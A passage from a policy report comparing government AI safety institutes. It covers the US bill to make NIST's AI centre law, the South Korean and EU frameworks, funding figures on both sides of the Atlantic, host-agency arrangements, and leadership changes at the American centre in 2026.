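Obernolte tried again on 4 June 2026, when he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft ran to nearly 270 pages and would have put the centre into law along with much else. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors split it up because Congress might have sent such a broad bill to as many as eight House committees. The part about the centre became the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with three other Republicans and one Democrat (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026).

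The 16 June text of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days after enactment to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST. An entry for the law's table of contents still has "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", the centre's name at the time.

The secretary would appoint a director within three months. The director would set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, covering classified and unclassified tests. The director would also have 180 days from enactment to define the "covered frontier systems" the law applies to. Much of the rest resembles the centre's existing task list. The director would have the right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. This would matter if a future commerce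 secretary wanted to keep the centre's findings inside the department.

The best-known limit in the bill applies only to staff appointed outside the usual civil service rules. The secretary could appoint up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff this way, with pay of up to the vice president's salary. The secretary could hire any number of other employees on ordinary terms, although people who can get jobs at AI companies may not accept them.

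The bill gives the director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The centre currently has no duty to report, but the bill would require the secretary to send two congressional committees an annual report on the centre's budget, its goals and how it measures them, and any gaps in staffing. The report would also assess new AI capabilities that could affect national security. The bill would allow the director to publish evaluations but not require it.

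On 25 June the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send the bill to the full House. According to the committee's record, members first adopted a substitute text from Obernolte with technical changes, then added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Obernolte also proposed removing the cap on special appointments and authorising more money, but withdrew both amendments. Roll Call reported that he acknowledged nobody yet knew the right number of experts or the right amount of money. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, promised to work on the funding before the bill went further.

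The bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September. That day, Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said Congress could combine the bill with others into a package eligible for a vote in December, Saxena reported. The bill will lapse if both chambers have not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors would then have to start again.

They would be starting again in a Congress with different priorities, after Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking a separate bill on the most powerful models, the FRONTIER Act, and might advance it without Obernolte. The 29–0 vote suggests that the centre itself is not the controversial part. Its supporters' difficulty may be that it has been put forward alongside more controversial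 proposals, such as overriding state AI laws.

### South Korea and the European Union

South Korea already has what Obernolte wants, a law that provides for its institute. The institute opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, and the act took effect in January 2026. Under Article 12, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute. The article lists the institute's work, including analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and safety technology, and cooperating with other countries, and allows the government to contribute to the costs.

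The word "may" permits the minister to run an institute but does not require it. A minister who closed the institute would probably not break the act, although the National Assembly would be entitled to ask why. The article gives the institute legal recognition and a list of tasks that a minister cannot change through an announcement alone, but no power to demand anything from companies.

The act does put duties on companies, but the minister enforces them. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks, and submit the results to the ministry. Officials can investigate suspected breaches and order corrections, and a company that ignores an order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The institute provides technical help but has no powers itself. A company might still take its requests seriously because the ministry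 backs it.

The European AI Office is different because it can act on what it finds. The European Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024, before the AI Act took effect. The act makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the Commission does this through the AI Office. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

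The office can first require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If that does not settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a risk that could spread across the EU, it can evaluate the model. It can demand access through the developer's normal interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

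A developer that breaks the rules, or refuses access for an evaluation, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. None of the British or American tests described so far could have led to any of these measures.

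The powers apply only to models that developers place on the EU market, and models that were there before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But the EU's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any current US state law, according to CSIS, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The act also requires the Commission to evaluate, by August 2028, how well the office works and whether it has enough powers and resources.

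### Would a statute make an institute better?

The most common argument for a statute is permanence. Obernolte told a House hearing that it would be unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law, but he wanted it to concentrate on standards, while Obernolte emphasised testing models.

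The American record supports this argument less than it might seem to, because the institute survived a change of party and the revocation of Biden's order without a statute. It did lose part of its mandate, including work on public safety and individual rights. A law listing those duties could have protected them. H.R. 9363 would not restore them. The bill would let the director assess any AI system he or she considered relevant, but that leaves the choice to an official appointed by the commerce secretary.

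The bill would not make the centre permanent either, because its provisions expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in December 2026, they would end in December 2031, about three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. A commerce secretary could then keep the centre going by announcement, as now, or let it close. Congress could also deny it adequate funding at any time before the provisions expired.

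A better reason to legislate is to give an institute powers, since only a law can give it a lasting right to see a model before release. Several American politicians want compulsory testing, but not all by the same body. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for 30 days, which the agency could extend by another 30. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, unless the government missed its deadline. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that NIST write safety standards and that developers be required to give qualified testers access, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework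 for Frontier AI*.

In July the White House was also reportedly considering a separate, independent regulator to vet models, based on the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Australia likewise plans an AI regulator separate from its institute. The debate over government power over developers therefore extends beyond whether the institutes that test models should have it.

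The American government has already used such power without a new law or the centre's mandate. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. It lifted the controls within weeks. This was a blunt way to control access to a model, and it suggests that when no suitable law exists, officials may still restrict companies by using laws written for something else.

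The case for a duty to report is also good, but a statute can restrict information as well as release it. H.R. 9363 would exempt anything a developer gave the director for the centre's work from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and would bar the centre from publishing it without the developer's consent. The public might therefore learn less about the models, even though Congress would learn more each year about the centre's budget and priorities.

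Supporters of informal institutes usually argue first, and correctly, that they can be set up quickly. Britain opened its institute a week after announcing it, with a team already at work, while American legislators have been trying to authorise theirs since 2024. But speed is only a reason to start without a statute, since a government can add a legal basis afterwards, as South Korea and the EU each did.

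The argument about flexible hiring is weaker, at least in the United States, where civil service rules already apply to the centre and a law could relax them. In July 2026 Kratsios told the House Science Committee that testing experts were hard to recruit because they could earn far more in industry. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods of government service, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. H.R. 9363 would help by allowing higher pay and appointments outside the normal process, but its cap of 15 would limit the benefit, which is presumably why Obernolte tried to remove the cap.

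The most serious objection to giving an institute powers is that companies might become less willing to cooperate. Developers may show unreleased models to testers, and discuss their weaknesses frankly, because the testers cannot punish them. If the same people could impose fines, a company's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer. H.R. 9363 is meant to prevent this by barring federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a company gives the centre about an activity to regulate that activity. Such a ban would encourage openness, but it could also leave a regulator in the absurd position of having to prove independently what another part of government already knew.

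Voluntary cooperation is also least reliable when the public most needs a test, because a developer with a worrying model has a reason to delay or refuse access. The best case is therefore probably for a narrow statute that gives an institute the right to test the most capable models before release and a duty to report on its work, and leaves penalties to a separate regulator. Whether fuller powers would damage cooperation is still largely a guess. The EU's powers have been in force for only four months, and the first good evidence will be how developers treat the AI Office over the next few years.

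## How the money is promised, approved and spent

Whatever its legal basis, an institute can only do the work it has money for in a given year. Its launch announcement is often a poor guide to that year's budget. News reports usually give the headline figure, which may cover several years. Before the money can pay a tester's salary, a legislature has to approve it, a host body has to pass it on and someone has to hire the tester. During this process, the sum can shrink, arrive late or turn out not to be new funding.

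### From the headline to the payroll

A headline figure is hard to interpret without the number of years it covers. In October 2026 the British Treasury promised £23 million "over the next three years", or a little under £8 million a year, to the AI Economics Institute, a public body that studies how AI affects jobs and growth. In the same press release, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026), it promised the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million without saying over how many years. The institute would gain £30 million a year if the money were spread over four years, or £60 million a year if it were spread over two, enough to double its planned budget.

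Large funding totals often include smaller ones. Britain's spending review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was in turn part of the science ministry's settlement. Adding the £240 million to the £2 billion would count the institute's money twice.

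Ministers can also announce the same money more than once. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced £8.5 million for research grants at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Her party lost the general election that July, and in October the new government launched the same scheme with more detail, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. A Budget can mix new money with old. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a commentary on that year's Budget by the trade association techUK, found new money for AI security but only repackaged money for quantum technology.

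The legislature has much more influence over funding in the United States than in Britain. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so Parliament almost never refuses money that the Treasury has agreed to. An American president can only ask Congress for money, and Congress may give more or less than the president wants. It often decides months after the financial year has begun.

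The money then goes to the host body, usually as a small part of a much larger sum, and the host may have some freedom to move it elsewhere. Congress tried to limit that freedom in its spending package for 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, agencies could not move funds to create or eliminate a programme without approval from Congress, or cut a programme's staff or funding by more than 5%.

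Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) housed the institute until July 2026. Its research spending plans, DSIT (2025), allow it to move money between years, take money from programmes that underspend and reduce funding for those that do not deliver. An institute that hired slowly could therefore lose money that ministers had already announced.

Spending takes time even after approval. The British institute planned to make the formal awards in the first phase of its grants scheme in February 2025, nine months after Donelan's announcement. That phase had £4 million for about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each. Because grants go to outside researchers, a budget that includes them overstates what an institute has for its own staff and computing.

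### The American centre's $10 million

Congress permits spending up to a certain level through one law, an authorisation, and provides the money through another, an appropriation. The American centre has had appropriations but no authorisation. FedScoop put its funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026 (1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026), the same as in each of the previous two years.

Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 spending bill, in which appropriators set out how they expected agencies to use the money. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for work through the centre. NIST could therefore have spent less than $10 million through the centre and still followed the instruction.

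Other people often drop those two words when they repeat the figure. In April 2026 a coalition of 26 organisations, including companies, universities and advocacy groups, asked House appropriators to give NIST and the centre more money. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026) described the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre. The Associated Press used the same word in November. Neither account is badly wrong, but a reader would not guess from them that the centre might receive less.

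NIST's own figure for the centre's existing funding is slightly different again, at $11.0 million. It comes from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), in which the agency's budget director and its director for policy presented its plans for 2027. They did not explain the difference, but perhaps the $10 million limit applies only to expanding the centre's work, not to all of its costs.

NIST, which hosts the centre, had less money for its own research in 2026 than in 2025, even though its main research account grew. Federal Budget IQ counted a $392 million increase in the account, but the NIST slides show that it included $405.3 million that members of Congress had directed to particular projects, mostly in their own communities. Without those projects, funding for NIST's laboratories fell by about 1.6%, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

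H.R. 9363, the Obernolte bill to put the centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call. That comes to $120 million over six years. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money through appropriations each year, and could choose a lower figure.

People who follow the subject closely still confuse authorization with appropriation. FedScoop wrote that the bill "provides" $20 million a year. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024) made the opposite mistake, describing money that Congress had appropriated as "authorized".

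In June, Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient". He withdrew an amendment that would have raised it to $100 million a year, but in July he still expected the right figure to be close to that. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured a higher figure, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Their agreement is encouraging for the centre, but the $100 million figure is so far only Obernolte's estimate.

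The table sets out the different American figures, which are easy to mistake for one another.

| Figure for the US centre | Annual amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Money that Congress provided |
| NIST's figure for the existing level | $11.0 million | The starting point for NIST's 2027 request |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28.0 million | A proposal to Congress |
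| H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | A proposed limit, in a bill that has passed only in committee |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | A proposed limit that he withdrew |

The administration's request for 2027 is $8 million more than the annual limit in H.R. 9363. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, the supporters of a permanent centre would have authorised less than the president requested, and appropriators who want to spend less could cite the lower figure.

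### Where fiscal 2027 stands

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but by early December Congress had not settled the centre's budget for the year. The president's request would more than double the centre's funding. NIST said the extra $17 million would pay for testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing leading Chinese models and assessing AI progress.

The same request would cut NIST's overall budget. Laboratory funding would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, even with the increase for the centre. Excluding the centre, it would fall from about $833 million to $701 million, a cut of nearly 16%. This could still hurt the centre if it relies on NIST's other scientists for help.

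The House Appropriations Committee approved its version on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). That version would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president wanted. The Senate's text came out on 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular spending for the departments and agencies the bill covers. Both committee texts are bargaining positions, and the final bill could differ from them.

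By 24 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A continuing resolution, a temporary law that mostly keeps agencies at the previous year's funding, runs until 11 December. The centre is therefore still funded at roughly its 2026 level, and the $28 million remains a request.

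Another temporary law looked likely. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House budget office had sent Congress a list of exceptions for a continuing resolution lasting until 31 March. Exceptions let particular programmes spend more than they did the year before. The examples in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Akin and Trapnell, 2026) include missile defence, submarines, a Moon programme and fighting wildfires. The centre is not among them, but neither article gives the full list.

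A delay until the end of March would last half the fiscal year, and at $10 million a year the centre would have about $5 million for that period. If Congress then granted the full $28 million, the centre would have six months to spend the other $23 million, more than four times its earlier rate, unless it could carry money into the next year. It could probably buy computing that quickly, but hiring takes longer.

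Some Democrats want a shorter extension, into January or February, because their party takes control of both chambers on 3 January. The coalition addressed its April letter to four people, including Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to chair the House Appropriations Committee. That gives the centre's supporters only some hope, since the letter named no sum and any spending bill still needs 60 Senate votes and the president's signature. If Congress passes nothing by 11 December, the government will face its third funding lapse of the year.

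### The British series

British funding is easier to follow because one ministry published planned sums for several consecutive years. The series starts with the £100 million in initial funding that ministers announced for the Taskforce in April 2023. This was not the institute's first annual budget, and it does not show what the testers alone had to spend, because the Taskforce had a wider remit.

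| Announced | Sum | Period | How it fits with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding | For the Taskforce, before the institute existed |
| May 2024 | £8.5 million | Several phases | For grants to outside researchers |
| June 2025 | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Four years of core funding |
| October 2025 | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26, then 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The later years are the same £240 million, divided by year |
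| October 2026 | £120 million | No years in the Treasury's press release | In addition to existing plans |

DSIT's figures in October 2025 showed that the £240 million announced in June meant £60 million a year for four years. That was about 9% less than the £66 million the institute was already due to receive in 2025/26. The June figure sounded like a large new commitment, but the ministry said the money was for "planned activity to maintain current operations", which describes a standstill budget.

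Inflation would reduce it further. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT's overall research budget was meant to grow faster than prices over the same period. The institute's planned share was £240 million of the £55.4 billion that the ministry broke down by organisation, or about 0.4%.

These are plans, and DSIT warned that its actual spending might not match them. They cover only research and development budgets, so they could leave out other costs. Checking them against actual spending will require the accounts of two departments, because the institute moved from one to the other partway through 2026/27.

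The extra £120 million raises the four-year total by half. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Healey, repeated the figure in his Budget speech, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury called the money "additional", and techUK also counted it as new. techUK had asked for more funding for the institute in its submission, so it was pleased with the result, but its judgement is more credible because it was willing to call the quantum money repackaged.

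The money probably covers the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, because those are the years left in the spending review and the Treasury gave the AI Economics Institute a three-year sum in the same package. If so, the institute would gain £40 million a year, bringing its total to £100 million a year. If the money were instead spread over four years from 2026/27, the total would be £90 million a year. Either would be a large increase on the standstill plan, but the annual figure is uncertain because the period is a guess.

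CNA, carrying a Reuters report, put the whole package at around £600 million before the Budget, and techUK counted more than £700 million afterwards. Most of this goes to bodies other than the institute. The largest part, £165 million, is for protection against biological threats, including a new laboratory that will also receive model credits from two AI companies. Another £40 million is for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. The unit's work sounds close to the institute's, so a report on "AI safety spending" could easily combine their funding.

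### Turning the totals into a comparison

Comparing two institutes' funding requires dividing each total by the number of years it covers and converting the results into one currency. Britain's £240 million over four years is £60 million a year, or about $80.3 million at the rate used in the Reuters report ($1 to £0.7472). The American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of that.

The Associated Press also estimated one-eighth in a November report published by ABC News. That estimate is right for the older British plan but too high once the extra £120 million is included. The Treasury had announced that money two weeks before the report came out. The table shows how much the fraction depends on the period.

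| Basis for the annual figure | Pounds | Dollars | US centre's $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK plan for 2025/26 | £66 million | $88 million | About one-ninth |
| UK plan for 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | $80 million | About one-eighth |
| UK plan plus £120 million over four years | £90 million | $120 million | About one-twelfth |
| UK plan plus £120 million over three years | £100 million | $134 million | About one-thirteenth |
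| UK plan plus £120 million over two years | £120 million | $161 million | About one-sixteenth |

The American side of the comparison could change as well. With $28 million, the centre would have about a third of the older British budget, or roughly a fifth of the new one if that money covers three years. With Obernolte's $100 million, it would have more than the older British budget but still less than the new one. Small exchange-rate changes matter much less than these choices.

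Comparisons of the institutes' funding have depended heavily on assumptions. In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared announced funding for the institutes of the US, the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore. The US had announced the least in total and was "middling at best" on an annual basis. The EU had not said how long its initial budget would last, so the group assumed five years. If it had assumed two, the EU's annual figure would have been two and a half times as high. France and Japan had not yet announced budgets for their institutes, and South Korea was still planning to set up an institute.

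That ranking is now two years old and is useful mainly as a warning about method. Several institutes are organised in ways that make a fair annual figure difficult to produce. The budget of the whole IndiaAI Mission would greatly overstate what India spends on safety, and the budgets of the organisations that host Singapore's and South Korea's institutes would also be too high. France's figure could instead be too low. If the public bodies in INESIA's network lend it staff and keep paying them, INESIA could do a fair amount of work with a separate budget close to zero.

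The same problem affects the British and American figures, though less severely. NIST asked for $87.8 million in 2027 to run and repair its buildings, none of which appears in the centre's budget. The Center for AI Policy complained in 2024 that the American institute was in a leaky building, so this subsidy may have been small. A good comparison would use the same items for each country (salaries, computing, grants and a share of the host's costs), but headline figures seldom make that possible.

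### Public testers and private spending

The institutes' budgets are small compared with the spending of the companies whose models they test. Reuters put Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, which is at least 1,200 times what the American centre received and about 150 times the British institute's older annual budget.

Advocates of more funding use comparisons like this to suggest that the institutes cannot keep up. The Center for AI Policy, for instance, argued that American investment in safety did not match American investment in developing AI. Such comparisons describe priorities fairly but are a weak estimate of what a public tester needs, because a company's operating expenses cover its whole business. Anthropic has to train its models, run them for customers, sell them and pay everyone involved, and an institute does none of this on a comparable scale.

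Testing a model is far cheaper than training it, because training uses huge numbers of chips for long periods, while an evaluation runs the finished model on a limited set of tasks. The British institute's first test of Mythos Preview on its cyber range took ten attempts. An institute has to build the range and pay people to check the results, but it can use the same range and staff for the next model. Companies may also supply some of the computing or let testers use a model without charge, and this help does not appear in a public budget.

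Company spending is more relevant to salaries, because an institute competes with developers for many of the same people and each side's budget affects what it can offer. If a tester costs $250,000 a year including overheads, which is a deliberately low assumption, the American centre's $10 million would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios was thinking of recruitment when he told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". The need to recruit is a stronger argument for a bigger budget than the ratio of 1,200 to 1.

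The companies do not seem to object. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support by August 2026, according to ABC News. OpenAI may have little to fear from a better-funded body that cannot punish it, and may prefer one capable federal tester to many state regulators. But the request is still some evidence of support, since more money could help the centre find more faults in OpenAI's models.

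A costed programme of work would be a better guide to the right budget than any comparison with Anthropic. It would set out how many models the institute expected to test each year, how many people and how much computing each test needed, and how much money the institute should keep for building harder tests. Without one, it is hard to judge whether $20 million, $28 million or $100 million is right for the American centre. But $10 million is probably too little. Congress has held the budget at that level for three years while the models and the centre's tasks have changed, and the administration, the bill's sponsor and the committee's leaders in both parties all want to raise it.

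## Where an institute sits in government

The body that hosts an institute can usually choose the institute's head, change its priorities and decide what it publishes. During 2026 the White House became increasingly involved in running the American centre, although the centre formally remained part of NIST.

### Seven forms of host body

Britain's institute is a unit of a ministry. Its staff are civil servants, and a minister directs their work and answers for it in Parliament. Australia has similarly chosen to make its institute a branch of its industry department. Such a unit can reach ministers quickly and use the ministry's lawyers, buildings and contracts from the start. But it is not a separate legal entity, so a government can move it in a reorganisation, as the British government did in July 2026.

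The American centre is part of NIST, a standards agency, which puts it two levels below a cabinet secretary. NIST's laboratories, experience in measurement and long-standing relations with industry suit a body that tests products and writes guidance. But NIST usually works slowly and in public, and a president worried about a dangerous model may want fast, private advice.

Japan put its institute in a public technology agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already worked on cyber security and ran national examinations for IT professionals. The industry minister appoints the agency's head and sets its goals for several years at a time, but the agency manages its own staff. The institute is therefore a little more independent of ministers than Britain's is.

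South Korea's AI safety institute is housed in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public research institute. The host can offer it experienced engineers and equipment, but also develops AI, so the testers may one day have to judge their own colleagues' work.

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to a university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre started in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million), according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the think tank CFG from about September 2024. Its academics could begin work on AI safety without waiting for the government to create a new body, but they still depend on public grants.

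France's institute, INESIA, is a steering group over existing agencies. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry guide it, and its members include the national cyber security agency, a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory. The members keep their own staff and budgets. India's institute is a looser network, in which a hub in the IndiaAI Mission gives research projects to universities and other partners. Both countries could draw on many specialists quickly, but neither has one large team that can set aside other work to test a new model.

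CFG expected new institutions to be faster and more flexible than adapted ones. Its main evidence was the European AI Office, which grew out of existing parts of the European Commission and still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as its head of AI safety within 74 days. The AI Office was preparing to enforce a large new law, which probably explains some of its delay in hiring. Singapore also adapted an existing body, yet CFG found that this body had already tested a frontier model for weaknesses.

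### What the host controls

The most important power is usually choosing the director. In the United States, the president nominates the head of NIST and the Senate must confirm the nominee, but the head of the AI centre needs no Senate vote, so the Commerce Department can appoint or replace a director quickly. A university or research institute normally has its own appointment process, although a ministry that funds the work may still influence the choice.

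An institute's host also determines much about its pay and hiring. A ministry has to fit testers into civil service grades or obtain an exception, while a university can use academic contracts and bring in students and visiting researchers. In France, each member agency hires under its own rules, so two people working on the same evaluation could have different employers, salaries and managers.

Testers can get security clearance only if a government body sponsors them, and they also need secure rooms and computers. A ministry with links to the intelligence agencies can arrange both more easily than a university with many foreign researchers. Without clearance, a team may be limited to testing general capabilities.

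An institute also relies on its host to buy or borrow computing power. Britain promised its institute priority access to the national AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers. An institute without such an arrangement has to rent computing power through its host's purchasing process, which may take longer than the time a developer gives it access to a model.

The American centre's funding request has to get through NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office before Congress sees it. A host agency that is cutting its other laboratories may not want to prioritise its newest unit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their computer systems. Half of the loan counts towards 2026, bringing the centre's money for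 the year to about $15 million. On that basis, Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, compared with eight times if only the centre's $10 million appropriation is counted.

A host that reviews a report before publication can catch mistakes, secrets or a company's confidential information, but it can also delay an embarrassing result. In June 2026, administration officials above the American centre's host, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause publishing its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo was relaying a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

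### Links with regulators, standards bodies and intelligence agencies

The British institute shares its findings with ministers, regulators and other departments under its 2023 policy paper. Regulators can use the findings but have no duty to act on them. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The centre's security specialists can tell the institute which attacks are realistic, and the institute's testers can tell the centre which ones new models make easier.

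Personal connections help too. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

In the United States, agencies share information through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security convened by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies can join the centre's tests and give feedback on them. Developers provide the models under voluntary agreements. The commerce secretary has made the centre industry's main contact in government.

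The centre is part of a standards body, so it needs no formal link to one. Similarly, the European AI Office doesn't need to send its test results to a separate regulator because it enforces the AI Act itself.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the leading role in assessing models' cyber capabilities to agencies other than the AI centre, which it does not mention. The White House told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the process. They had to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary acting through NIST. The NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model, and the order does not list Commerce or NIST among those the director consults on that decision.

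The centre may still do some of the technical work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the order left unclear which organisations should do tasks such as developing the tests. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wanted the centre and the NSA to work together, and argued in a letter to two White House officials that this would help companies as models improved. He also asked that the centre's research be published where possible.

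Other decisions in 2026 suggest that the centre had little influence. In June the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, made the formal decision to block foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but the publication Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department was among the named participants but the centre was not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

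Transformer also compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside recent models. In them, the companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none. This is reasonable evidence that the British testers are doing useful work, but weaker evidence that the Americans are not, because the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May and companies may have received findings that they did not publish.

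In July the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber-attacks. Khanna (2026) cited that result in a letter to the commerce secretary about the centre's lack of a permanent leader.

### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026, the Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. He lost the job within days, but accounts of how it happened differ. According to the Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

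Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder account, also from unnamed sources, in which Burns had not finished joining when the department picked someone else. An earlier version of her article said he was leaving the centre. The department's only on-the-record statement named his replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. If the Post was right, the White House overruled the host on its most important appointment.

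Fall left after three months. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July, citing two unnamed sources, and a named Commerce spokesperson confirmed it to Axios the same day (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the centre while still running NIST. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In its April statement, the department had called him the "next Director" and given no time limit.

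Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in an August letter that public reporting showed the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. The evidence that Fall was ousted is thin. Khanna says earlier in the letter that Fall resigned, and one of the articles he cites dates from June, before Fall left. The administration has not explained the resignation.

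On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information on the centre's management. In the version CNA carried, a senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. They were Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. If this is correct, the arrangement began around the time Burns lost his job and was in place for most or all of Fall's time as director.

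The same report said three senior staff, whom it did not name, were set to move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Both claims came from unnamed officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

In an 8 November Associated Press report published by ABC News, two former government officials, also unnamed, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits the October plan but does not confirm that the three officials had moved. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The AP called the centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, which is misleading because it is part of NIST and has no legal independence.

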